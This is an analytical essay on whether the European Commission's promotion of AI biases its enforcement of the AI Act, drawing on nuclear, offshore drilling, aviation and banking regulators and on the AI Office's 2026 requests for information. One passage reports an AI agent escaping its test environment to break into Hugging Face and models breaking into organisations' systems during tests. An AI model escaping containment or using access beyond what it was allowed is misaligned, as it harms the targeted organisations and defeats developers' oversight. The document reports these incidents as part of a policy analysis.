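The most obvious objection to the first premise is that most frontier developers are American, while the Commission's industrial policy mainly favours European companies. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy* (October 2025), Virkkunen said the goal was "to spark innovation and make our businesses more competitive around the world", referring to European businesses. The supercomputing time and the Grand Challenge prize have gone to European recipients. The EU is also unlikely to buy shares in AI companies, an idea the Trump administration has been considering, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). Without shares, the EU would not have the most direct kind of stake,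 in which a regulator loses money when it fines a company it partly owns.

The objection is right about direct support, but the Commission has other reasons to want American developers' goodwill. Its adoption targets depend on European companies and hospitals being able to buy good AI products, many of which run on American models. Its investment targets require private money, and the gigafactory tender allows the largest American cloud companies to become anchor customers. If one American developer left Europe, its customers could move to another, so its departure would probably set back the Commission's goals only modestly unless several developers left together or the company was also a major investor.

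The Commission has a much clearer stake in European developers. A case against Domyn over EUROPA would target the winner of the Commission's own prize. Zenner and Koomen argue that the Commission also has an incentive to spare national champions when it needs their governments' support for a new law or the EU budget. It needs that support now, because most of the public money for the gigafactories depends on the next budget. A case against Mistral, the best-known French developer, could therefore be awkward while the Commission needs France's support for that budget.

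In the model, *L* is large and positive for a European champion. For an American developer, it is positive if the company brings investment or products that the Commission wants, and negative if the company's troubles would help a European competitor. The objection therefore refutes the simple claim that promotion makes the Commission lenient towards Silicon Valley companies. Promotion could still bias enforcement, but unequal treatment seems more likely than general leniency.

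The second premise concerns how much damage enforcement would do, which depends on the measure. Fines may do little. Zenner and Koomen cite a report that Google earned back a €2.4 billion competition fine in fourteen days, and they conclude that isolated fines do not change the conduct of companies of that size. If so, such fines should not drive the companies out of Europe either, and the Commission has less reason to fear losing investment by imposing them. An order to restrict or withdraw a model, by contrast, would harm every European company that had built on it and set back the Commission's efforts to spread AI.

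### Does enforcement help promotion?

The Commission's answer to this argument is that trust and innovation support each other. Its *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) called trustworthiness a prerequisite for the uptake of AI, and said a clear regulatory framework would build trust among consumers and businesses and so speed up adoption. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, has since condensed this into a slogan in its *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*: "no innovation in AI without adoption, and no adoption without trust in the technology".

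Virkkunen took the same line in 2026. Two days before the enforcement powers took effect, Fortune reported, she called the start of enforcement "an important step towards AI that people and businesses can understand and trust". In late August, after hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic, she presented the AI Act as a safeguard against hostile actors who might exploit the technology (Borak, 2026, *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says*).

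If this is right, the second premise is mostly wrong. Enforcement would advance the Commission's industrial goals, *L* would be negative for a legitimate reason, and the theory of competing tasks would not apply. The argument is surely partly true. A hospital will hesitate to buy a diagnostic system if it cannot tell whether anyone has checked the model inside, and a serious accident could set back adoption for years.

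But the claim is about the long-run effect of rules in general, whereas the Commission decides one case at a time. A decision against a popular model may strengthen trust in AI in five years but disrupt thousands of European businesses this year. The disruption affects identifiable companies, quite possibly during the same commissioner's term, while the benefit is spread over the whole market and no official can show how much of it came from a particular fine. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning about measurement therefore applies even if enforcement and promotion are complementary in the long run.

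Trust also depends on what people believe about enforcement, which can differ from what the authority does. Opening an investigation may reassure the public, while a finding that a widely used model is dangerous may alarm it. An authority that wants trust mainly to increase adoption therefore has more reason to look vigilant than to publish alarming findings.

When the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in 2025, it argued that applying the high-risk rules on time would raise costs and slow innovation. In doing so, it conceded that regulation and innovation can conflict in the short run, when regulators make most enforcement decisions.

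### Who weighs the two goals, and what binds them

The third premise is the easiest to confirm, because the AI Office's director and her superiors up to Virkkunen are responsible for both tasks. The College votes on fines, which reduces the conflict somewhat, since most of the other commissioners are not responsible for AI investment. Majone thought the whole College should decide only when a case involves great uncertainty or a serious clash of values, and that individual decision-makers should have more autonomy in routine cases.

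An official can hold both responsibilities without letting one influence the other. Judges and tax inspectors regularly set aside consequences that the law tells them to ignore, and the specialists in the AI Safety unit probably care more about dangerous models than about gigafactories. For them *w* may be close to zero. The risk is greater among senior people who must defend all of the Commission's AI policy in public.

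Zenner and Koomen note that EU law requires national authorities that enforce, for example, data protection law to be independent, but they find no equivalent requirement for the Commission, which combines legislative, political and enforcement functions. This claim goes too far, because the EU treaties require the Commission to be independent and forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles everyone to impartial treatment by its institutions. These rules protect cases from outside orders and personal prejudice, but they do not require the Commission to ignore its own industrial policy when it chooses which cases to open.

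The courts also check the Commission, but mainly against harshness, since a developer that escapes investigation has no reason to sue. When a developer challenges a fine, the Commission must prove an infringement. A fine imposed when B is zero, as can happen in the model, could therefore survive in court only if the breach were real but harmless, such as an incomplete document. Protectionist enforcement would more likely involve strictness about small breaches by foreign companies than baseless fines. The fourth premise is therefore stronger where the Commission does too little than where it does too much.

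### What one would expect to observe

An absence of fines would not be enough to show that promotion had weakened enforcement, because the Commission might be short of staff or evidence, or the developers might be complying. Bruegel wrote in March 2026 that there was no evidence yet that the Commission had wrongly enforced its digital laws. It explained that such evidence is hard to find because usually only the Commission and the company know enough to judge whether an investigation should have begun. Looking at which developers the decisions favour, and when, is more informative than counting the decisions, because each possible cause would produce a different pattern.

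| Cause | Developers that would get milder treatment | When |
|---|---|---|
| Role conflict | those whose investment or success matters to a Commission programme | around tenders, awards and investment announcements |
| Capture | those that lobby most or supply the regulator's expertise | at any time |
| Foreign pressure | those from the country that makes the threats | during trade disputes |
| Lack of staff | all of them, especially in technically difficult cases | until the AI Office has hired enough experts |

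The most useful comparison would be between two developers with similar breaches, where only one developer matters to a Commission programme. If promotion biases enforcement, that developer would be expected to get longer deadlines, more informal talks and smaller penalties. The difference should be greatest for moderately serious breaches, and greater for orders to restrict or withdraw a model than for fines, since such orders harm adoption more. A foreign developer with a strong European competitor and no plans to invest in Europe would be expected to get the opposite treatment, with more investigations into minor breaches.

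Bias should also be visible inside the Commission. If the specialists in the AI Office care mainly about the law and their superiors also care about investment, more cases should stall on their way from the investigating unit to the College than the evidence can explain. Outsiders would need internal documents or testimony to see this, but they could notice an investigation that goes quiet shortly before a large investment announcement.

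Some decisions would count against the argument because they would visibly harm the Commission's own programmes. For example, the Commission could open proceedings against a cloud company that was negotiating to rent space in a gigafactory, or designate EUROPA as a model with systemic risk even though its training compute fell below the threshold. With so few frontier developers to compare, one or two such decisions may be more informative than any AI enforcement statistics for years to come.

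## What other regulators with two mandates show

The Commission has been able to fine AI developers for only a few months, but governments have combined promoting dangerous technologies with regulating their safety since the 1950s. Official inquiries blamed this combination for several serious failures. The results of separating the two tasks are less clear.

### Nuclear regulators in the United States and Japan

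In 1954 the US Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the new industry and regulating its safety. According to the *History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which succeeded the AEC as regulator, the AEC tried to protect the public without holding back the industry's growth, which was difficult in such a new field. The AEC also developed reactors itself, so it had a direct stake in the technology.

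The AEC first tried to separate its two roles internally. In 1961 it placed its regulatory staff under a director who reported to the five commissioners rather than to the general manager, who was in charge of reactor development. The commissioners still ran both sides. The development side still controlled the money for safety research, and it gave priority to the breeder reactor, a new design, over the safety of the reactors that companies were already building. At public hearings on emergency cooling in 1972 and 1973, scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the agency's safety rules.

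President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate energy research agency began work the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC (2014) has since credited the split with leading the way to credible oversight of the industry, though the agency was judging the reform that created it.

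In March 1979, four years after the split, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC had licensed it the year before. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that some of the AEC's promotional attitudes had survived in the NRC, which had inherited much of the AEC's staff. It recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. The accident suggests that officials keep their habits when they move to a new agency, but it does not prove that the split was useless, since nobody knows how the AEC would have supervised the plant.

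Japan kept its regulator inside the promoting ministry for much longer. From 2001 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was supposed to check NISA's work. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

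The Japanese parliament appointed an independent investigation under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which reported in July 2012. It called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. It found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the level of the site could cause a total loss of power, but NISA had not made TEPCO act. The investigators criticised NISA's place in the ministry, its lack of expertise and its dependence on TEPCO for information. Because role conflict, regulatory capture and a shortage of experts were all present, the case cannot show how much harm each did.

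In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and it is attached to the environment ministry. A "no-return rule" restricts its staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power, so they need not worry about offending a future employer. The authority introduced stricter standards in 2013 and applied them to existing reactors as well as new ones. In 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first such refusal, and it was costly for the operator. However, the disaster had also turned much of the public against nuclear power and led to changes in the safety law, so separation does not fully explain the stricter approach.

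### The separation rule in EU nuclear law

The EU requires its member states to separate nuclear regulation from promotion. A 1994 international convention required an effective separation, and the EU included a similar rule in Directive 2009/71/Euratom. After the Fukushima accident, the Commission proposed strengthening the directive, and the member states did so in 2014.

Under the amended Article 5, the regulator must be "functionally separate" from any body concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. It may not seek or take instructions from such a body when it regulates. The article also obliges each member state to ensure that the regulator:

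- bases its decisions on robust and transparent safety requirements;
- has its own adequate budget and is responsible for spending it;
- employs enough qualified staff;
- has procedures to prevent and resolve conflicts of interest;
- can publish safety information without another body's clearance, unless this would endanger an overriding interest such as security.

Under the directive, a member state may designate one authority or several, and could in principle leave regulation in a ministry rather than a free-standing agency, provided that the regulators are separate in function from the people who promote nuclear energy. A government could hardly meet that condition by putting a promotion unit and an inspection unit under the same director and giving that director the final say on both.

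The AI Office is organised in much that way, and it has no separate enforcement budget. This is legal, because the directive covers only nuclear safety and binds only member states. But the directive weakens any claim that separating the two tasks is impractical or foreign to European administration, since the Commission itself monitors whether governments comply with it. A defender of the AI Office could reply that a reactor accident can make a region uninhabitable, while most breaches of the AI Act would do far less damage. That reply is more convincing for a missing summary of training data than for a breach of the Act's systemic-risk duties, which exist because lawmakers feared serious harm on a large scale.

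### Offshore drilling and the Minerals Management Service

The US government had a financial stake in the industry that its Minerals Management Service (MMS) supervised. From 1982 the MMS, part of the Department of the Interior, leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in payments from oil and gas production, and regulated the safety of offshore drilling. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

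In January 2011, a national commission appointed by President Obama found that the pursuit of revenue had crowded out safety regulation at the Minerals Management Service (MMS), and that the agency's staff lacked the training and money to supervise deepwater drilling. By then, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar had ordered the agency to be split up. A new office took over revenue collection in 2010, and two new bureaus took over leasing and safety in 2011.

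Christopher Carrigan, an American scholar of regulation, questions this diagnosis in *Structured to Fail?* (2017). The MMS already handled revenue collection and offshore regulation in separate divisions, and the revenue staff were based mainly in Colorado, far from the Gulf. Presidents and members of Congress had also wanted more offshore drilling for years, and would have pressed even a regulator with no other task to allow it. If political demand for oil explains the weak oversight, splitting up the MMS removed only a minor cause.

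The safety bureau's later record partly supports Carrigan's doubts. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the bureau's restructuring had not resolved long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. Splitting the MMS also made coordination harder, because officials who lease a difficult area of seabed need to know what their safety colleagues have learned about drilling there. But Carrigan's argument does not rule out that the MMS's structure was partly at fault. The two divisions shared a director, and a director with limited time can neglect safety even if the inspectors never think about revenue.

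### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the clearest case of a government changing a regulator's mandate without changing much else. From 1958 the law required the FAA to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that one of the causes was the FAA's failure to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in the type of cargo hold the plane had. The Board had recommended them after an earlier fire, but the FAA had decided that the cost outweighed the benefit. That decision may have reflected concern for the airlines, but an agency devoted only to safety might have made the same calculation.

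Congress removed the word "promoting" from the FAA's duties in October 1996 and made safety the agency's highest priority. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they were responding to public perceptions of a conflict between promoting aviation and regulating safety, and did not expect the FAA to change its organisation or functions. The law still directed the FAA to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

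The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. After an eighteen-month investigation, the majority staff of the House of Representatives' transport committee criticised the FAA for leaving much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf but answered to Boeing managers. They also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

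Removing the promotional mandate from the law did not prevent this. But the FAA is a weak test of separation, because Congress changed a few words and kept the same managers and the same dependence on the industry. The crashes are better evidence that a regulator can be too close to a company even when it has no formal duty to promote it. The two crashes also should not be taken to represent the whole period. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash with a large loss of life, even though Boeing employees were doing certification work for the FAA throughout.

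### Do independent authorities do better work?

Inquiries usually follow disasters, so these cases leave out regulators that had two mandates and avoided serious accidents. Statistical studies can compare authorities that failed with others that did not, but most research on independence concerns competition authorities, which do not promote a particular industry. It also examines independence from politicians rather than from the task of promoting an industry.

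In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, Koop and Hanretty (2016) studied competition authorities in 30 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 2005 to 2014. They scored each authority's formal independence on 18 features of its legal design, such as the length of the head's term and the grounds for dismissal. They measured the quality of its decision-making by its star rating in the *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication that surveys lawyers, economists and others who deal with the authorities and adds its editors' judgement. Their statistical model for ranked categories used 315 yearly observations and controlled for staff numbers, legal powers, the general effectiveness of the country's government and other differences.

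In the model, an authority that is average in every respect has a 20 per cent chance of receiving four stars or more. If its independence rises to the top fifth of the sample, that chance increases to just over 40 per cent, a larger effect than hiring 100 more staff. Formal duties to report to politicians did not improve quality and may have lowered it, perhaps because routine plans and reports take up time.

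Some authorities don't fit the average result. Germany's Federal Cartel Office had one of the lower independence scores but rose to five stars, while Mexico's authority had the highest score of all after a 2013 reform but earned three. The ratings also depend on people who often represent companies under investigation, and in the one year for which Koop and Hanretty report a response rate, only about one in seven of the invited experts replied.

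A more serious limitation is that the study leaves out authorities inside government ministries, because ratings were available for too few of them. It therefore compares more and less independent agencies with each other, not with a department like DG CONNECT. Some authorities in the study also assigned part of their staff to consumer protection or to regulating particular sectors and were rated no worse for it, so having several tasks was not harmful in itself. But none of these tasks resembles attracting investment from the companies under supervision.

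Guidi (2015), in *The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, looked for effects on the economy instead. He compared the 27 countries that were EU members in 2009, using 432 observations from 1993 to 2009. His independence index combined 34 indicators and ran from 0, for a country without an independent competition agency, to 1. He reasoned that if independence makes enforcement more credible, foreign companies should invest more and consumers should pay lower prices. He found no significant effect on foreign investment or prices. In the models with all the controls, the margin of error was so wide that a benefit and a harm were both possible.

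This result undermines the claim that investors reward a country for making its regulator independent by law, which advocates of a separate AI authority could otherwise use. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of enforcement. Consumer prices, as Guidi points out, result from billions of transactions, and even excellent action against cartels might not visibly affect them. His earlier paper *Does Independence Affect Regulatory Performance?* found that formally more independent authorities investigated more cases and issued more decisions, although a count of decisions gives a trivial case the same weight as one against a multinational. The two results are compatible, since an authority can work harder without a measurable effect on the whole economy.

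Formal independence may matter less than actual independence, meaning how independently officials take decisions in practice. Ma (2010), in *Competition authority independence, antitrust effectiveness, and institutions*, found that actual independence was associated with more effective competition enforcement, whereas formal independence was not. Actual independence might improve enforcement, but the effect might also run the other way, because an authority that wins important cases might gain enough prestige for politicians to leave it alone.

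Bruegel goes too far in presenting Guidi's study as confirming Ma's finding. Guidi did not measure actual independence and only suggested that it might explain why he found no effect. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) conclude in *The independence of regulatory authorities* that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Koop and Hanretty, however, see considerable evidence that legal protections tend to make agencies in established democracies more independent in practice. These views are compatible if legal protections make actual independence more likely without guaranteeing it.

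Bruegel also cites a wider survey of research, mostly on utilities and financial services, in which studies found either that independence improved regulation or that it made no significant difference. Bruegel infers from this evidence and from theory that delegating enforcement of the EU's digital rules to an independent authority would "greatly improve" it. A modest improvement is a more defensible expectation, and only if the agency is independent in practice.

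### Lobbying and bank supervision

An independent agency can still yield to the companies it supervises. In *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, published in 2018, the economist Thomas Lambert found that supervisors were 44.7 per cent less likely to take enforcement action against US commercial and savings banks that lobbied. This is a relative reduction, so if a bank had a 4 per cent chance of facing action without lobbying, lobbying would lower it to about 2.2 per cent.

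Banks that lobby differ from other banks in many ways, such as size, so a simple comparison could mislead. Lambert therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a bank lobbies but have no other connection with enforcement. In a 2015 version of the paper, with data from 1999 to 2012, these were the distance from the bank's headquarters to Washington, because lobbying is cheaper for a bank near the capital, and the number of offices the bank had at the start (Lambert 2015). The method works only if both factors affect enforcement solely through lobbying, which nobody can fully verify. For example, regulators might also treat a bank that began with many offices more carefully because its failure would hurt more people.

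A more innocent explanation is that sound banks lobby to show supervisors, who know less about the banks' finances than the banks do, that they need no punishment. If so, banks that lobby should be safer and more profitable than the rest. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Lambert reported that their default risk was instead 12 per cent higher and their return on assets lower by almost half. He considers regulatory capture the better explanation, but accepts that some role for information is hard to rule out. In *Bank Lobbying*, Igan and Lambert (2019) reviewed the wider research and also found it consistent with capture.

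These results are evidence about capture rather than role conflict, but they give advocates of an independent AI agency a reason for caution. Lambert found the effect at all three federal supervisors he studied, including the Federal Reserve, which has strong legal protection from politicians. The effect was largest at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which is funded by fees from the banks it supervises. Lambert also cites a study by Gordon and Hafer (2005), who found that political connections affected enforcement by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress had created that agency to end the AEC's role conflict, yet it was still open to influence.

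Closeness to industry does not always make a regulator lenient. Among the studies Lambert discusses, Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found no evidence that the prospect of a job in banking explained why state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones. Shive and Forster (2014) found that a financial company was more likely to face action from a regulator after hiring one of that regulator's former employees. A ban on moving from a regulator to the industry it oversees might therefore improve enforcement less than its supporters hope.

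### How the AI Office compares

The AI Office resembles the older regulators most closely in its leadership. The table sets out the position of each regulator before any reform.

| Regulator | Stake in the industry | Who was responsible for both tasks | Did companies need approval in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC | developed reactors and encouraged their use | the five commissioners | yes, to build and operate a reactor |
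| NISA | its ministry promoted nuclear power | the industry minister | yes, to build and operate a reactor |
| MMS | sold leases and collected royalties | the director | yes, to drill a well |
| FAA | had a legal duty to promote aviation | the administrator | yes, for a new aircraft design |
| AI Office | supports AI development and uptake | the Office's director and her superiors | no, not for a general-purpose model |

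The AEC's experience suggests that who controls the budget and makes the final decision matters more than which unit an investigator works in. This is relevant to any plan to separate the AI Office's units but leave them under the same leadership.

Like other regulators, the Commission also depends on companies' knowledge. Boeing employees certified parts of their own company's aircraft, and AI developers carry out most of the safety evaluations of their own models. The Commission can demand access and run its own tests, but it needs experts who can tell when a developer's evaluation is poor. An independent agency would also be short of these experts and would have to recruit from the same small group.

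Unlike the MMS, which brought in more money when companies produced more oil, the Commission collects no royalties when a developer sells more AI. Its stake is mainly political, in the success of its programmes and investment targets. The Commission comes closest to the AEC's position with EUROPA, the model that it chose and supplied with computing time. None of the older cases is comparable to a European authority supervising American developers. They all concern leniency towards domestic companies that a government relied on, so they do not show whether the Commission might be too harsh on foreign ones.

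The lack of advance approval could make a regulator's bias harder to detect in AI than in aviation or nuclear power. A nuclear regulator has to decide whether a plant may operate, and investigators can later examine that decision and its reasons. A developer can release a general-purpose model in the EU without the Commission's permission, and the Commission may never open a case. An inquiry after an AI accident might therefore find only a file that officials never pursued, with no decision to examine.

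## How the Commission has enforced the rules so far

The Commission influenced how developers comply with the AI Act well before it could fine them. Complaints about its conduct also began before then, with the Code of Practice of 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has sent two rounds of questions to the leading American developers. By early December, it had not announced any fines or formal proceedings against developers of general-purpose models.

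### The Code of Practice

The AI Act describes the duties of these developers only in general terms. Article 55, for instance, requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains in more detail how to meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this in another way. Anyone who influences the Code therefore influences what the AI Office will later accept as compliance.

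In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the Code, and it gathered comments in plenary sessions and workshops. Two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, claimed in 2025 that large technology companies had more access to the drafting than others and had "weakened the rules around advanced AI". Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Commission denied that companies had better access.

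A month later the two groups objected to the choice of consultants. The AI Office had hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS to support the drafting. Wavestone had announced in 2023 that it would help Microsoft introduce its AI assistant, Copilot, in French companies, and it won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, the year the drafting began. Intellera belongs to the Accenture group, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. The Commission's tender had excluded bidders with conflicting interests that might affect their work. The groups argued that the Commission should have rejected both consultancies, and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in the EU institutions but cannot overrule them. In 2020, in a case about the asset manager BlackRock, the Ombudsman had already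 warned the Commission about giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market concerned.

The commercial ties are documented, but they do not show that the consultants made the Code more lenient. Rightsholders and publishers thought that earlier drafts conflicted with copyright law, while technology companies found them too restrictive. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the final version. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed nothing. Meta's refusal suggests that the industry did not get everything it wanted, although a company may also reject a lenient code because it would prefer to have none.

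The dispute is about lobbying and contractors' private interests, so it is weak evidence that the Commission's roles as promoter and regulator conflict. An independent agency that hired the same consultancies would have had the same problem.

### The envoy for industrial AI

Critics of Jim Hagemann Snabe's appointment in June 2026 likewise objected to private interests. As special envoy for industrial AI, Snabe, the chair of Siemens, was to advise on policies that affect companies he had ties to. Siemens sells industrial AI, and its chief executive had publicly called for changes to the AI Act the year before. Snabe also sat on the boards of Google Cloud and C3.ai, an American company that sells AI software to businesses. The AI Office supervises Google as the developer of the Gemini models.

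The Commission replied that Snabe would suspend his role on several boards, including those two, until his term ends in March 2027. It said it had also put safeguards in place for afterwards, when he may return to industry. Its spokesman gave no details when journalists asked about the risks, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). With his board roles suspended, Snabe does not have to serve the companies and the Commission at the same time. But he may still expect to return to the companies, and the public cannot judge whether the safeguards address that risk without knowing what they are.

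Snabe's task is to help European industry make the most of AI and to write a report with recommendations. His job does not include investigating developers, and his outside interests are separate from the Commission's conflict between promoting and regulating AI. A Commission without enforcement powers might well have appointed him too, although the appointment does fit the critics' picture of an institution that values industry's help.

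### From voluntary access to the first requests

Until August 2026 the Commission could examine the most capable models only if their developers agreed. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without obtaining access. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no AI law to enforce, had already tested Mythos directly. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. In June, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that from August companies would have to comply with requests for access.

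Two incidents then made the question urgent. In mid-July an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. In late July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

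Days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines, a European association of small technology companies complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face attack with "silence". Researchers and civil-society groups wrote to von der Leyen and Virkkunen, urging them to use the new powers with resolve. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, who expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years". That period would end by early February 2027.

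The Commission's procedural rules for evaluating models and imposing fines entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. A legal summary on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* quoted the post.

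The requests covered safety and copyright. On safety, the Office asked how companies secure their models, use outside experts to test them, and monitor them once they are on the market. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. On copyright, the Office asked how companies comply with EU law and told them to provide summaries of their training data.

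A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq applies that figure to the copyright requests alone, which would make the total higher. The Commission named no recipients until October, when Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)).

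The Office sent its copyright requests to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq. This rewarded cooperation, since a developer without a proper summary could avoid a formal request by talking to the Office. Many regulators work this way because talks take fewer resources than a case, and Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. But outsiders cannot see what the Office accepted in the talks. Before enforcement began, leading commercial developers had described their training data only in broad terms, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. If some of them were in informal talks, the Office may have been pressing them for more detail, or it may have settled for too little.

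### What followed in the autumn

The Commission took a sharper public tone in September, when a spokesman said it was high time for developers to put their affairs in order and get their most advanced models under control, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. The Commission's power to evaluate models had taken effect a month earlier, but he said it was still setting up secure environments in which it could test them itself.

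On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss cases in which developers had lost control of their models. In her speech to the panel, Virkkunen mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed these details but noted that her outlet had not verified the report. "Investigating" is also ambiguous. The AI Office was making inquiries, but a request for information comes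 before formal proceedings, and in November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as something the Commission could begin later.

On Friday 6 November the Office sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. All the companies had answered the August requests by then, and the Office was still analysing the replies.

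Explaining the new questions, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission did not have the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). If a developer knew of a serious incident and did not report it, the Commission may have a breach to pursue. But the AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a company might argue that it did not have to report a break-in with milder consequences. If the company did not know about the incident, its monitoring may have fallen short of its duties.

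On 2 December, the day the AI Act's ban on systems that create sexual images of people without their consent began to apply, the Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reported that the Commission sent these questions under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The questions therefore show little about how the AI Office treats the developers of frontier models.

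### How many people enforce the rules

Journalists have put the number of enforcement staff at 36, 38 and about 40, and all three figures seem to describe a single unit, AI Safety. In June 2026 Virkkunen told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in that unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). At the end of July a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 38 in AI Safety and 34 in Regulation and Compliance. Stan's figure of 36, published the same week, was for the unit that evaluates models, and probably reflects a slightly different date or way of counting.

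The two units that do most of the enforcement therefore had 72 people together, half of the Office's staff. Touzet's estimate that about 35 people work on enforcement is closer to the size of one unit than to the two combined.

The news agency AP reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the Office by 38 people, but according to Soares the Commission had only proposed these posts, which depended on the EU's budget for 2027. The Commission had earlier said it needed 53 posts for its new tasks under the AI Omnibus, and moving 15 existing staff into them would leave 38 to fill. If these are the same 38 posts, many of the new recruits will supervise additional AI systems or run the regulatory sandbox, rather than examine frontier models.

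Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, has long argued that the AI Office is too small. In December 2024 he called for at least 200 staff in the compliance and safety units alone, according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That is nearly three times the number the units had in July 2026. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Neither figure is based on a known workload, because nobody has yet seen how much work a full case against a frontier developer takes. But such a developer can easily assign more lawyers and engineers to one case than the AI Office has in both units.

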